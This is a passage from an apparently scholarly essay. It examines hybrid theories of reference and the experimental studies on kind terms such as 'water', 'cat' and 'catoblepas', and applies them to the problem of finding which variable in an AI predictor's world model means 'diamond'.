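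Leask and colleagues studied only two models, both small, and say that they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Their results leave open whether a network has fixed variables, but they show that an engineer who used this tool would get a different set of candidates for each dictionary size. The blue square example also suggests a problem for "diamond". If nearly every diamond in the training data came from a mine, a single latent for "mined diamond" would let the autoencoder use one fewer entry, and the engineer might find that narrower kind and no variable for the lattice alone.

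Splitting can also leave her with no variable to pick out. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied an attribute with two values, the order of two names in a sentence. Its autoencoders split the attribute into ten or more latents. Each was active for a small set of sentences that overlapped little with the others, and had no clear meaning. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds and on different data learned similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting alone did not explain the splitting. The paper adds that the splitting need not mean the autoencoders failed, since the attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the network's states.

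If the presence of a diamond were split in this way, the procedure would find no candidates, as if the word referred to nothing, even though the fragments together would track the diamond well. The procedure keeps only variables that are among the causes of every grounding, and each fragment would be among the causes of only a few. The engineer could allow combinations of variables as candidates, but then she would have far more candidates to exclude.

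Some of this may come from how researchers train the autoencoder. *C²R (2026)* attributes both splitting and absorption (where a general latent stays inactive on examples that a more specific one covers) to training that enforces sparsity one example at a time. It adds a penalty that encourages the autoencoder to choose latents consistently across examples, and reports considerably less splitting and absorption without reconstructing the activity less accurately. A remedy like this would make the engineer's list more stable, but someone would still have to choose its length.

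### Variables that two models must share

Wentworth and Lorell instead look for conditions under which the choice of model would not matter. They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples. Those examples carry little information, so a baby must have narrowed down the possible referents almost completely before hearing the word. If that is right, people never consider most of the 2ᵐ kinds, and neither would a machine with the same few candidates.

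Their conditions are the two that the temperature of a gas meets. If Λ is the hidden variable and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two observations, then the observations are independent given Λ:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

and each of them is enough to determine Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so there is only one, apart from differences in labelling. That is the uniqueness that the hybrid theory has trouble providing.

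The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same result unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

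But a natural latent doesn't always exist, and which one exists depends on the observations. Suppose someone breaks two chips from a stone, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are what people learn from each chip.

- If people only look at the chips and handle them, the natural latent can't distinguish a diamond from a perfect imitation, because the look and feel of one chip has to be enough to work out its value.
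- If a laboratory measures everything about both chips, either chip reveals the lattice, but it also reveals the isotope proportions. These match from chip to chip and vary from stone to stone, so the lattice alone doesn't account for everything the chips have in common. The natural latent has to include both.
- If the laboratory measures only the crystal structure and the element, the natural latent is the carbon lattice.

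In the second case the lattice is still a function of the natural latent, so a machine that had the latent could answer a question about the lattice, but only if it interpreted the question as being about the lattice. The engineer has to choose which observations count before the theorem can pick out a variable, much as she had to list what the jewellers noticed before she could use Stanford and Kitcher's test.

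## What happens when the sortal is wrong?

The sortal in the vault example, "a kind of material substance", is true of diamonds and caused trouble only because it fitted too many variables. A false sortal is worse because it excludes the right variable. The hybrid theory requires the description in a speaker's mind to be true of what they are naming, so a speaker with the wrong category in mind names nothing. Philosophers have tested this consequence on a series of cases, most of them imaginary, and disagree about several.

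### Cats that turn out not to be animals

Putnam suggested that cats might turn out to be automata, and Kripke added that they might be demons planted by a magician. If we discovered either, a hybrid theorist whose sortal was "that animal species" would have to say that there are no cats. Kripke was inclined to say instead, and took Putnam to agree, that cats had turned out not to be animals. He thought the original concept of a cat was just "that kind of thing", a kind people identify from examples.

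Reinikainen agrees with Kripke. Whoever named cats noticed that they had whiskers, hunted and were cute, and would have noticed the same things if the creatures had been demons. The word refers to whatever explains those properties, which would be something other than ancestry and genes if cats were demons. But a hybrid theorist can't use Kripke's "that kind of thing" as the sortal, because it rules out nothing, and any more informative sortal could be wrong.

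In Papic's version, kangaroos turn out to be angels. She reports that Deutsch thinks people could still refer to kangaroos, and that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can refer to something they are so badly wrong about. Researchers have also tested experimentally how other speakers judge such cases.

Miller's example of the magnet is a real case. If medieval writers thought of a magnet as a stone that attracts iron, then according to the hybrid theory they were talking about magnets. But some of them also believed that garlic destroyed a magnet's power, and if that belief had been part of their sortal, the theory would imply that they were talking about nothing. So whether speakers refer to anything depends on which of their beliefs served as the sortal, and Devitt and Sterelny allow the sortal to be a thought that the speaker is unaware of having. A hybrid theorist who is free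 to choose the belief afterwards can always choose a true one, but then the theory no longer predicts when naming will fail.

### Sparrows and an elephant that turn out to be machines

In an example of Thomasson's, ornithologists coin the term "Key sparrow" for what they take to be a new race of sparrows in the Florida Keys. They later find that every specimen was a robot that a birdwatcher had planted. On the hybrid theory, the ornithologists named nothing, and Thomasson accepts this. She thinks we would say that there are no Key sparrows, rather than that Key sparrows are robots.

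Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists failed to name a species and accidentally named a kind of machine. People can fail at what they intend while succeeding at something else, as when someone copies a friend's address wrongly and sends a letter to a stranger. Reinikainen adds that the ornithologists, once they knew the truth, might well keep "Key sparrow" as the name of the robots, and he thinks the hybrid theorist has to explain why they could not already have named the robots.

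The story about Adam and the elephant comes from Ron Mallon, who holds a hybrid theory. Suppose Adam intends to name an animal species, but the creature in the forest is a robot. A hybrid theorist would conclude that he has named nothing, while Deutsch thinks he has named the robots. Yet Deutsch agrees with Thomasson about the sparrows, arguing that the ornithologists, unlike Adam, fixed the reference of their term by description. Reinikainen objects that the two stories are very similar, and that Deutsch needs a way to distinguish descriptive naming from causal naming that doesn't depend on which verdict seems right.

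The ornithologists' intention may well have been more specific than Adam's, but neither the stories nor the names establish this. Deutsch could point out that "Key sparrow" contains the word "sparrow", so it is natural to read it as a description, whereas "elephant" was a new sound. But a name of this form can still refer even if the description is false. People who say "koala bear" are referring to koalas, which are marsupials, not bears.

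### Words that refer to nothing

The hybrid theory and its rivals can agree that "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Reinikainen accepts the hybrid explanation for theoretical words like this one, that the associated description was false, but rejects it for ordinary words. He holds that an ordinary word fails to refer when no super-explanatory property makes the supposed examples members of the same kind. The robot sparrows have such a property, because their common maker, design, materials and function explain their similarities. The people accused of being witches had no such property, since they were unlucky individuals and victims of prejudice, and nothing in them explained why they should belong together.

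To show that false beliefs about witches are not what makes the word "witch" empty, Reinikainen imagines that most of the people called witches really did have strange powers. The powers came from Martian technology they had found and kept secret, not from a pact with the Devil. If we would then say that witches were real, the false belief about the Devil is not enough to make the word empty.

The case of the witches therefore supports the requirement of a true description less strongly than it seemed to, because the hybrid theory and Reinikainen's test both give the right result. But Reinikainen doesn't know how much similarity his test should require for a word to refer. Most victims of the witch trials were women, so they did have something in common. He also mentions in a footnote that they all belonged to one social kind, people treated as witches. A society that believed in hereditary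 witchcraft might even create a referent for "witch" by classifying people this way.

### Which of descriptivism's faults return

The hybrid theory avoids the argument from ignorance because people who borrow a word need no identifying description of its referent, and their mistakes about the referent don't stop them from referring to it. Even people who ground a word can be wrong about most details. A settler who named the platypus without realising that it was a mammal would have succeeded if he thought of it as an animal.

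He would have failed if he had thought of it as a kind of reptile. The hybrid theory inherits descriptivism's problem with error because it requires the grounders to have the right category in mind. Papic considers this a serious problem, since cases of ignorance and error were the strongest reason for abandoning descriptivism. Such errors are rarer under the hybrid theory, because people are less often wrong about whether something is an animal than about who proved a theorem. But the consequences are worse. In the Gödel case, descriptivism gives the name the wrong referent for the people who make the mistake. Under the hybrid theory, if the grounders had the wrong category in mind, the word has no referent for anyone, including borrowers who have the right category.

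The theory also shares a problem with descriptivism, which makes it true by definition that Socrates drank hemlock if that is how people identify him, even though this is a historical discovery. Similarly, if "animal" is the sortal for "cat", then anyone who knows how people introduced the word can know that all cats are animals without examining one. If the things we call cats turned out to be demons, we would have to conclude that there are no cats, not that cats are demons.

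Hao discusses the same problem for scientific terms and replies that a description may help fix a word's reference without becoming part of its meaning. This explains why a child can use "cat" without knowing that cats are animals. It doesn't allow for the discovery Kripke imagines, that cats are not animals, because on the hybrid theory the description must still be true for "cat" to refer to anything.

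### A reporter with a false category

People long believed that fire could not harm a diamond. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier and others burned diamonds, and in 1797 Smithson Tennant showed that they consist of carbon. Suppose the jewellers who supplied the groundings for the vault thought of a diamond as "a kind of stone that fire cannot burn", while the predictor has learned enough chemistry to represent the carbon lattice as able to burn. When the engineer applies the sortal, she has to reject the lattice, even though it is the correct referent.

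The result depends on how strictly the engineer applies the theory. If she requires a variable to pass both the causal test and the sortal, no variable qualifies, and the reporter outputs that there are no diamonds in the vault or anywhere else. This error is easy to notice because it contradicts every scene in which people can see the stone. She therefore learns before any theft that one of her conditions is wrong, though not which one.

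Under a lenient rule, she would look for the variable that fits the sortal and comes nearest to passing the causal test. That could be the variable for colourless sapphire, a hard, transparent stone that doesn't burn and that jewellers have used to imitate diamond. A reporter that relied on this variable would output "no" when the owner's diamond was on the pedestal and "yes" after a thief replaced it with a sapphire. The labelled scenes would expose this mistake too.

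Another possibility is harder to detect. A predictor that has learned how people react to what they see may have a variable for whether a jeweller would *believe* that there was a stone of the kind that fire cannot burn. Nothing in the vault satisfies the jewellers' description, but the jewellers believe that something does, so a search for the closest fit may select this variable. It agrees with every correct label but goes wrong when a thief fools the camera, so the reporter would be a human simulator. Reinikainen's footnote about witches describes something similar. When a word's description fits nothing, the examples may have nothing in common except people's habit of applying the word to them. The engineer could exclude this variable by insisting that a belief about a stone is not a stone, but a lenient rule accepts imperfect fits, so she would have to decide which imperfections to accept.

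She could instead be lenient about the description. Putnam recommended a "principle of the benefit of doubt", which Hao discusses. When a speaker's description fails because of a mistaken belief, we should assume that the speaker would have accepted a reasonable reformulation. Niels Bohr described electrons wrongly, but he would have accepted corrections, and later did, so his word "electron" referred to electrons. The jewellers would surely have given up the part about fire, and the lattice would then fit their description again. Putnam denied that the same principle would make "phlogiston" refer to oxygen, because the reformulation would be unreasonable. Hao objects that Putnam gives no criterion for what is reasonable. An engineer can at least ask living jewellers what they would say if they learned that diamonds burn, but she can't ask the people who introduced the word.

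Iikawa and Sasaki replace the speaker's willingness to be corrected with later science. Lavoisier wrongly thought that oxygen was the source of all acids, yet they take him to have referred to oxygen because he also associated the word with some descriptions, such as how to produce the gas, that modern chemistry accepts and explains. If we treated the predictor's chemistry as the later theory, we would get the right result for diamonds, since the lattice explains why they sparkle and scratch glass. But on this account a later theory is relevant only if the people who hold it are disposed to think that they and the earlier speakers are talking about the same thing. The predictor only predicts video and doesn't judge whether its variables are what jewellers were talking about. People would have to make that judgement themselves instead of getting it from the theory.

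### Why a better model exposes more mistakes

A predictor that had learned only the chemistry of 1750 would not have caused this trouble, because it would have represented diamonds as stones that fire can't burn, and the lattice's counterpart in its world model would have satisfied the sortal. The engineer compares the sortal with what the model represents, so a false category causes trouble only when the model doesn't share the mistake. The more a model knows that people don't, the more of their false categories it will contradict, and people want a reporter mainly for models that know things they don't.

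The history of physics gives some idea of how often this might happen. Early experimenters firmly believed that an electron always had a definite position and momentum, and a fixed mass and charge. As Hao explains, quantum mechanics contradicted the belief about position and momentum, and quantum field theory has made even the fixed mass and charge controversial. Putnam worried about a general argument from such cases. If a word refers to nothing whenever its users' theory is false, then no scientific term from fifty years ago referred to anything, and we should expect the same of ours. Under a strict rule, the engineer would face this problem all at once, because the predictor may already have the theory that contradicts ours.

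The risk of a wrong sortal is probably small for "diamond", because the category "a kind of material substance" has survived every revolution in chemistry so far. The risk may be greater if the owner asks whether a guard *intends* to rob him. The sortal for "intends" is presumably "a kind of mental state", and a model might predict people's behaviour very well without containing anything that fits our idea of a mental state.

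### Selectivity against robustness

The more a sortal excludes, the more likely it is to be false, and a toy calculation shows how quickly the risks add up. Suppose that the engineer starts with 64 candidate variables, one of which is right. Each condition she adds to the description halves the number of candidates and has a 0.95 probability of being true. After *n* conditions:

candidates left = 64 / 2ⁿ

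chance that every condition is true = 0.95ⁿ

| Conditions | Candidates left | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 100% |
| 1 | 32 | 95% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 86% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 2 | 77% |
| 6 | 1 | 74% |

Six conditions narrow the candidates to a single variable, and there is about a 74 per cent chance that all six are true. This assumes that a true condition never excludes the right variable, that a false one always does, and that each condition removes exactly half of the remaining variables. In the other 26 per cent of cases, the variable left is the wrong one. Real conditions would sometimes conflict and leave no candidates, and then she would at least know that something was wrong.

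The calculation also assumes that the conditions are true or false independently of one another, which is unlikely. If cats are demons, then "animal", "mammal" and "animal species" are all false. If the six conditions were always true or false together, the chance that all six are true would be 95 per cent. In the worst case, where no two are ever false at once, it would be 70 per cent. If there were 1,024 candidate kinds, as ten extra properties allow, the engineer would need ten conditions, and the chance would fall to 60 per cent even if they were independent.

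Whether she should add a condition depends on how she uses the remaining candidates. If she has to choose one at random, she should add conditions until one is left, because each condition doubles her chance of choosing correctly and then multiplies it by 0.95. After three conditions, a random choice would be right only 11 per cent of the time. If the reporter answers only when all the candidates agree, she may do better to stop early. Such a reporter needs only to have the right variable among its candidates, and after three conditions there is an 86 per cent chance that it is among the eight that remain. However, the reporter will answer "unclear" more often if she stops early.

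### Can weaker categories or more samples help?

Devitt and Sterelny's examples of suitable categories, which Jutronić quotes, include "material object" as well as "animal". If cats proved to be automata, they would still be material objects, so a hybrid theorist who had relied on the weaker category could agree with Kripke about them. Demons, however, might not be material objects. A weaker category also excludes less, and replacing a few strong conditions with many weak ones need not be safer. Suppose that each weak condition is 99 per cent likely to be true but removes only a tenth of the remaining candidates. The engineer would need about forty conditions to narrow 64 candidates to one, and the chance that all forty were true would be about 67 per cent.

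A weak category works better if something other than a category narrows down the remaining candidates. Stanford and Kitcher excluded most of the candidates for "diamond" by asking what explains the properties that jewellers had noticed. Jewellers are seldom wrong about such properties, for example whether a stone scratches glass.

Multiple grounding is another source of robustness, since true groundings might outweigh false ones. If three jewellers each have a 95 per cent chance of having a true category in mind, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. But mistakes about categories are rarely independent. Everyone who thought that fire could not harm a diamond had learned it from the same tradition, and if cats are demons, nobody who called them animals was right. Multiple grounding therefore helps with stray samples, such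 as a piece of quartz among the diamonds, and with the occasional odd belief, but not with a false belief that everyone shares.

New groundings can later repair the word. Raatikainen points out that a name people first introduced by description may later attach to its bearer through perceptual contact, as "Neptune" probably did. Once people know that the cats are demons, they can go on calling them cats, with a better category in mind. An engineer who discovers that the lattice variable contradicts the jewellers' sortal could ask them to look at the samples again, this time thinking of a diamond as "a kind of crystal". She can do this before there is any theft, but only if she has noticed the contradiction and the jewellers can understand the new category.

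Reinikainen's structural test would not need the repair. The engineer would look for a variable that explains most of what the samples have in common, and declare the word empty only if she found none. She would never have to apply "stone" or "mineral" to a pattern of activation. The machine's model of what people call diamonds would fail the test, because calling a stone a diamond does not explain why it is hard. This is a considerable advantage over the lenient rule.

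The test gives the same result for fraud as for honest mistakes, though. If a dealer had given the people who introduced "diamond" only glass copies of one design, those people would have named the glass copies, just as the ornithologists named the robots. Some people would welcome that result and others would not, and Reinikainen allows that we may call "Key sparrow" empty simply because we decide to use the word that way.

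### Descriptions that survive a change of theory

Even Reinikainen accepts that a description is necessary for things nobody can perceive, such as electrons. Hao illustrates why with a story adapted from Berent Enç. A gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning his teacup is broken. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has some idea of what Snowwhite is like, perhaps from teeth marks on the lettuces.

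The philosopher of science Stathis Psillos therefore combines a cause with a description. On his account, as Hao sets it out, a term *t* refers to *x* if and only if:

*x* causes phenomena Φ, and *D*(*x*)

where *D* describes how *x* is supposed to bring about Φ. "Phlogiston" doesn't refer to oxygen because oxygen does not play the part in burning that chemists gave to phlogiston. Psillos recognises that the size of *D* is a serious problem. If the description is too rich, probably nothing will satisfy it once the theory changes, and if it is too thin, it fits too much. This is the trade-off in the toy calculation. Psillos answers that scientists generally take care to include enough but not too much. Hao doubts this, because the early descriptions of electrons included several properties that physicists have since rejected.

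Hao's remedy is to add the experimental conditions to the description. An electron does not generally have both a definite position and a definite momentum, but a cloud chamber, an early device that made the paths of particles visible, is too coarse for this to matter, so electrons in it appear to have both. The experimenters only needed to know how to build the chamber, not the limits of their theory. Similarly, Joseph Priestley produced a gas in 1774 by focusing sunlight on mercuric oxide, found it much better to breathe than common air, and named it "dephlogisticated air". His explanation was wrong, but his instructions still produce oxygen, so Hao concludes that he referred to oxygen. The remedy doesn't work for phlogiston, because no set-up makes burning things release it.

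Serebrinsky and Borge (2021), in *Términos teóricos y teorías híbridas de la referencia*, argue that Psillos's theory isn't a genuine hybrid. In his earlier version, *D* lists the essential properties of a kind. That list would pick out the kind by itself, which makes the causal condition redundant, and most speakers don't know the essential properties. In his later version, *D* lists stable properties that the kind might have lacked. Two such descriptions can pick out the same thing, as "the evening star" and "the morning star" both pick out Venus, but then the descriptions again fix the reference. When the descriptions in two theories conflict, at least one is false, and the term in that theory refers to nothing. They add that if a theorist allows the description to be incomplete, false or unknown to speakers, the theory becomes purely causal.

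Hao's version can answer the point about conflicting theories, since a description limited to certain conditions can remain true when the theory changes. Devitt and Sterelny's version is also less vulnerable than Psillos's. Their sortal is incomplete but still has to be true, so it makes a difference to reference without replacing causal contact. Serebrinsky and Borge themselves allow that refuting Devitt and Sterelny might take further arguments.

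An engineer could rewrite the jewellers' sortal in Hao's way, although Hao's account covers only unobservable kinds. The engineer would replace the false belief that fire cannot burn a diamond with the true one that a diamond held briefly in a candle flame does not burn. The lattice variable would satisfy this description, but so would the variables for sapphire and quartz. The engineer would still need another condition to exclude them, for instance that the stone scratches sapphire.

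## Do people use kind words as the hybrid theory says?

The arguments about demon cats and robot sparrows depend on what philosophers would say in those situations. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have asked other people about similar stories. Their results matter to the engineer because a standard for locating human concepts should match how people use their words. If most people would still call the demons cats, a rule under which "cat" refers to nothing is not a rule for their concept.

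Most of the experiments test something broader than Devitt and Sterelny's theory, which requires only the people who ground a word to categorize its referent correctly. Experimenters usually use "hybrid theory" for the view that a kind term has one meaning, and that causal history and descriptions both help determine what it refers to whenever anyone uses it. The descriptions mostly cover surface features, such as being clear and drinkable. The main competitor is the ambiguity theory, on which a kind term has a descriptive meaning and a separate causal one, much as "bank" has two meanings.

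### Mixed judgements

Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, ran two experiments in which descriptive and causal information could each influence what people took a term to refer to. The terms were for natural kinds and for nominal kinds, such as bachelors, which exist by convention. People used both sorts of information, and their judgements did not differ reliably between natural and nominal kinds.

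If half the answers in such an experiment follow the description, half the participants may be consistent descriptivists and the other half consistent causal theorists, or each participant may go by the description in some cases and by the causes in others. The average is the same either way, so an experimenter has to compare each person's answers across cases to distinguish the two. Genone and Lombrozo found that the same individuals relied on both sorts of information, so a mixture of pure descriptivists and pure causal theorists could not explain the variation. They suggest that a hybrid theory may fit better, but leave open how the two factors combine.

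Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue instead that kind terms are ambiguous and that the conversational setting shifts them between two readings. Martí (2015), in *General Terms, Hybrid Theories and Ambiguity*, observes that the two teams report similar variation but explain it in entirely different ways. If a kind term has a single meaning, it is hard to explain why the same person's use of it would shift. Ambiguity explains the shift, but then something has to determine which meaning a speaker has in mind.

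Nichols and colleagues hold that the speaker's intention determines which reading applies. They concede that ordinary speakers seldom intend one reading over the other, because a sentence like "There is water in the Hoover dam" is true on both, and they consider this harmless. The vault owner is in the same position. Whenever he has seen something that looked like his diamond, it was his diamond, so he has had no reason to decide which reading he means. He would need to decide only after a theft, when he may not know that anything has changed.

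Johnson and Deutsch (2021), in *Fake gnus!*, deny that the experiments support the ambiguity theory. They think the standard arguments against descriptivism count equally against a theory on which every kind term has a descriptive use. They also cite Kripke's test for ambiguity. If a word has two unrelated meanings, we should expect some other languages to have a separate word for each, as we would for "bank". If no language did this for "water", that would be evidence that it has a single meaning.

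Johnson and Deutsch also read Genone and Lombrozo as studying how people find out which kind a term refers to, rather than what makes it refer to that kind. The distinction is fair, since someone may identify petrol by its smell even though the smell isn't what makes it petrol.

### Is a catoblepas a wildebeest?

Devitt hoped that ordinary usage would vindicate the purely causal theory for biological kind terms. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) adapted a story that Nichols and colleagues had used. In the story, medieval researchers described the catoblepas, an animal like a bull, with scales on its back, poisonous breath, and a head so heavy that it always hung down. No such animal has ever existed, but historians discover that the researchers had seen wildebeest, which often hold their heads low to graze. The researchers had mistaken the rough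 manes for scales, and had probably inferred the poisonous breath from the poisonous plants that wildebeest eat.

Devitt and Porter showed this to 80 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. This method, elicited production, lets people use the word in their own sentences. Some wrote that catoblepas are wildebeest and still roam Africa, and others that catoblepas never existed. Devitt and Porter discarded 27 answers that did not clearly fit either view. One of these combined the two views, saying that catoblepas were actually wildebeest and so there was no such thing.

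They then gave other groups statements to judge, with these results:

| Task | Answers counted | Catoblepas were real | Catoblepas never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what textbooks should say | 53 | 57% | 43% |
| Judge whether catoblepas were real animals, falsely described | 38 | 89% | 11% |
| Judge whether catoblepas did not really exist | 40 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Choose between the two statements | 38 | 58% | 42% |

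People mostly agreed with whichever statement they saw. When 62 others judged both statements, one after the other, 31 contradicted themselves, 30 of them by accepting both. Yet 92 per cent of those who judged a single statement rated their confidence at 7 or more out of 10.

An ambiguity theorist can say that people charitably chose whichever meaning made the statement true. Devitt and Porter reply that people choosing between two meanings should have noticed both and been less sure of their answers. They also cite an earlier experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja, in which only 17 per cent of participants chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". The experimenters' hybrid theory also has trouble explaining people's confidence. It allows that there may be no fact about what the word refers to when causes and descriptions conflict, so people should presumably find such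 cases hard.

Devitt and Porter conclude that the test was faulty. The participants had first seen the word only moments earlier, so it had no established meaning for them, and they had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. Devitt and Porter still count the results as indirect evidence, since people would presumably guess that a new animal word worked like the ones they already knew. This seems reasonable, but it supports only a weak conclusion about any particular word.

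Under Devitt and Sterelny's version, what "catoblepas" refers to depends on the sortal. If the medieval researchers thought of a catoblepas as "a kind of animal", their sortal was true of wildebeest, and the word refers to wildebeest. A pure causal theorist would give the same answer, and 43 per cent of the people who wrote their own sentences disagreed with it. If the sortal was "a kind of animal with scales", the word refers to nothing, and the other 57 per cent were wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people require a true category, because wildebeest are animals and so the broad category was true.

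An earlier study came closer. Devitt and Porter report that Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) asked people about "cat" and other common kind terms. One pair of statements said that Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal, and that Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars. A significant number of people contradicted themselves by giving both statements in such a pair the same truth value. In one experiment 58 per cent of responses fitted the causal theory, and in another 76 per cent did. Neither figure gives much support to a strict rule that a word refers to nothing if the category associated with it is wrong, but a story about Martian robots may not reveal much about how people normally use "cat".

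### Liquids that look like water

Experiments on familiar words avoid the problem of novelty. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a substance or animal on Twin Earth whose underlying nature differed from that of gold, water or tigers. Some were told that it looked just like the familiar kind, and others that it did not. They could answer that it was the same kind, that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately was not in another.

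Among people who read about a lookalike, the two-sense answer was the most popular for all three words, chosen by 68 per cent for gold, 54 per cent for water and 42 per cent for tigers. Between 25 and 37 per cent gave the usual philosophical answer, that the thing was simply not a member of the kind. Some people probably chose the two-sense answer because they were unsure. Among people who read about something with neither the appearance nor the underlying nature of the kind, 15 to 25 per cent still chose that answer, although the thing belonged to the kind in no sense. This accounts for more than half of the tiger figure, but less than a third of the gold and water figures.

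In a second version, 182 people rated the two halves of that answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For things with the right appearance, average agreement was 4.73 that they belonged to the kind in one sense and 4.39 that they did not in another, both only a little above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that people might be describing a borderline case rather than using the word in two senses, as someone might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a way and not tall in a way.

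They also found that the purpose of a question affected the answer. They told 456 people that a university had to supply students with water for a science test, that a town banned home pools of water without approval, or nothing about the purpose. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule than under the university's. They found the same pattern for gold and tigers with matching rules.

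They also described a more realistic case, laboratory fish with altered genes that looked and tasted like salmon but belonged to a different scientific category. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. This is better evidence than the Twin Earth stories, but context explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings online and 6.5 per cent among the students. The shift could also occur if "salmon" had a single meaning. Orange juice may count as healthy when people care about vitamins and not when they care about sugar, without "healthy" having two meanings.

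A later experiment did not support the ambiguity theory. In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), 600 people read about newly discovered samples that looked like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure, and answered one of three types of questions. The results fitted the view that underlying essence alone decides whether something belongs to a kind. The scenarios were much like those of Tobia and colleagues, so the two studies' results may differ because of how the questions were worded.

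Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2020) also tested the reverse case, in which a sample has the familiar deep structure but lacks familiar observable properties. In Devitt and Porter's example of such a case, H₂O on another planet is, mysteriously, a greenish solid up to about 800 °C. People's judgements about five kind terms, including "tiger", depended on shared deep structure, but a sample also had to have the familiar observable properties to some extent. The judgements varied by degree, in proportion to how similar the sample was to ordinary ones. No participants contradicted themselves.

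Devitt and Porter doubt the second finding. The structure of water is supposed to explain why it is liquid and clear, so people who learn that a substance is solid and green for no known reason may conclude that its structure isn't really the same as water's. They suggest instead using an animal whose unusual appearance has an ordinary environmental cause. Their doubt seems justified, but it doesn't affect the finding that judgements are gradual. They think this finding may favour a hybrid theory, because it is hard to explain with a purely causal or purely descriptive theory.

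### Chemists and everyone else

The answer may also depend on who is speaking. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople in five experiments that built on Barbara Malt's 1994 work. Malt found that people believed tea contained more H₂O than salt water (91 per cent against 83), although they call only the salt water "water".

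Mazzuca and colleagues asked 45 laypeople and 46 chemists to estimate the percentage of H₂O in either 47 liquids that Italians call water or 47 similar liquids that they don't. For the liquids called water, laypeople's estimates averaged 69 per cent and chemists' 96 per cent. For the other liquids, laypeople's estimates averaged 51 per cent and chemists' 68 per cent, while the true average was about 76 per cent. Both groups thought that the liquids called water contained more H₂O, and the gap was not reliably larger for chemists.

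Other participants rated how typical each water was and how central it was to human life. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.87 among laypeople and 0.80 among chemists. Estimated H₂O content did not help explain laypeople's typicality ratings. It helped slightly for chemists, raising the share of variation explained from 65 to 67 per cent. In a later experiment on which sentences people found acceptable, chemical composition had a clearer role for chemists.

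These ratings are weaker evidence about reference than they seem, because a person can think sea water is less typical than tap water without doubting that it is water. Some philosophers also hold that coffee is water, and that people call it something else because a more informative word is available. But Mazzuca and colleagues give reason to expect that experts and laypeople will rely on different properties, so an engineer who took all her evidence from mineralogists might arrive at a sense of "diamond" that differs from the owner's.

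Country and education may also matter. Mazzuca and colleagues report a ten-country study by Machery and others. In it, Indian and Indonesian participants were more likely than Americans to judge by underlying nature in a story about transformed lemons, but less likely in a story about water. Better-educated people relied more on underlying nature, especially in the water story.

### Intuitions or usage

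The disagreement about what these experiments show is partly about what counts as evidence. One method is to ask people what a term refers to, or whom a speaker is talking about. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich used this method for proper names in 2004. They found that many people's intuitions fitted the causal theory and many others' fitted descriptivism, with differences between cultures. Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja used the same method for kind terms, as did Genone and Lombrozo.

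Devitt and Martí object that being able to use a word does not make someone an authority on what makes it refer. Devitt and Porter add that rewording a question slightly can change people's intuitions considerably, and that the intuitions sometimes conflict with how people use the words. They would rather watch people use the words.

In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues reply that most of Devitt's criticisms miss their point. They were asking what variation in intuitions implies for philosophical arguments that take a theory of reference as a premise. In the terms of Hansen's *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, this is a negative project, which challenges a way of doing philosophy. The engineer needs results from a positive project, which builds a theory of language, so she can accept their criticism of philosophers and still want better data.

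True-or-false questions fall between the two methods. Anyone who judges "Catoblepas never existed" to be true is committed to saying that catoblepas never existed, so the judgement is a kind of use. But the experimenter supplies the sentence, and the table above shows how much difference that can make. Elicited production avoids this problem, but Devitt and Porter had to discard a third of the answers.

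For the vault, usage is the better evidence, because the owner's question is itself a use of the word. But the engineer needs to know what jewellers say once they have all the facts, which is why the experimenters' stories include the chemistry or the history. A jeweller who sees a good fake through the camera will call it a diamond, and a rule that counted this as correct usage would favour the human simulator. She should also let jewellers use their own words. If she asks them only to confirm that something is a diamond, many may agree, even though many might also have agreed that it wasn't.

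### A rule for each word

Devitt and Porter conclude that no one theory fits every kind term. On their account, what fixes a word's reference depends on the interests the word serves. Biologists use "echidna" to explain things, so for them it refers to animals with a certain underlying nature, whatever that turns out to be. Biologists also use "predator", but an animal is a predator because it preys on other animals, so a description probably fixes the reference. "Water" and "salmon" serve both practical and explanatory purposes and are probably hybrid for most people. "Water" may be ambiguous for chemists, who regularly use it one way at work and another way at home.

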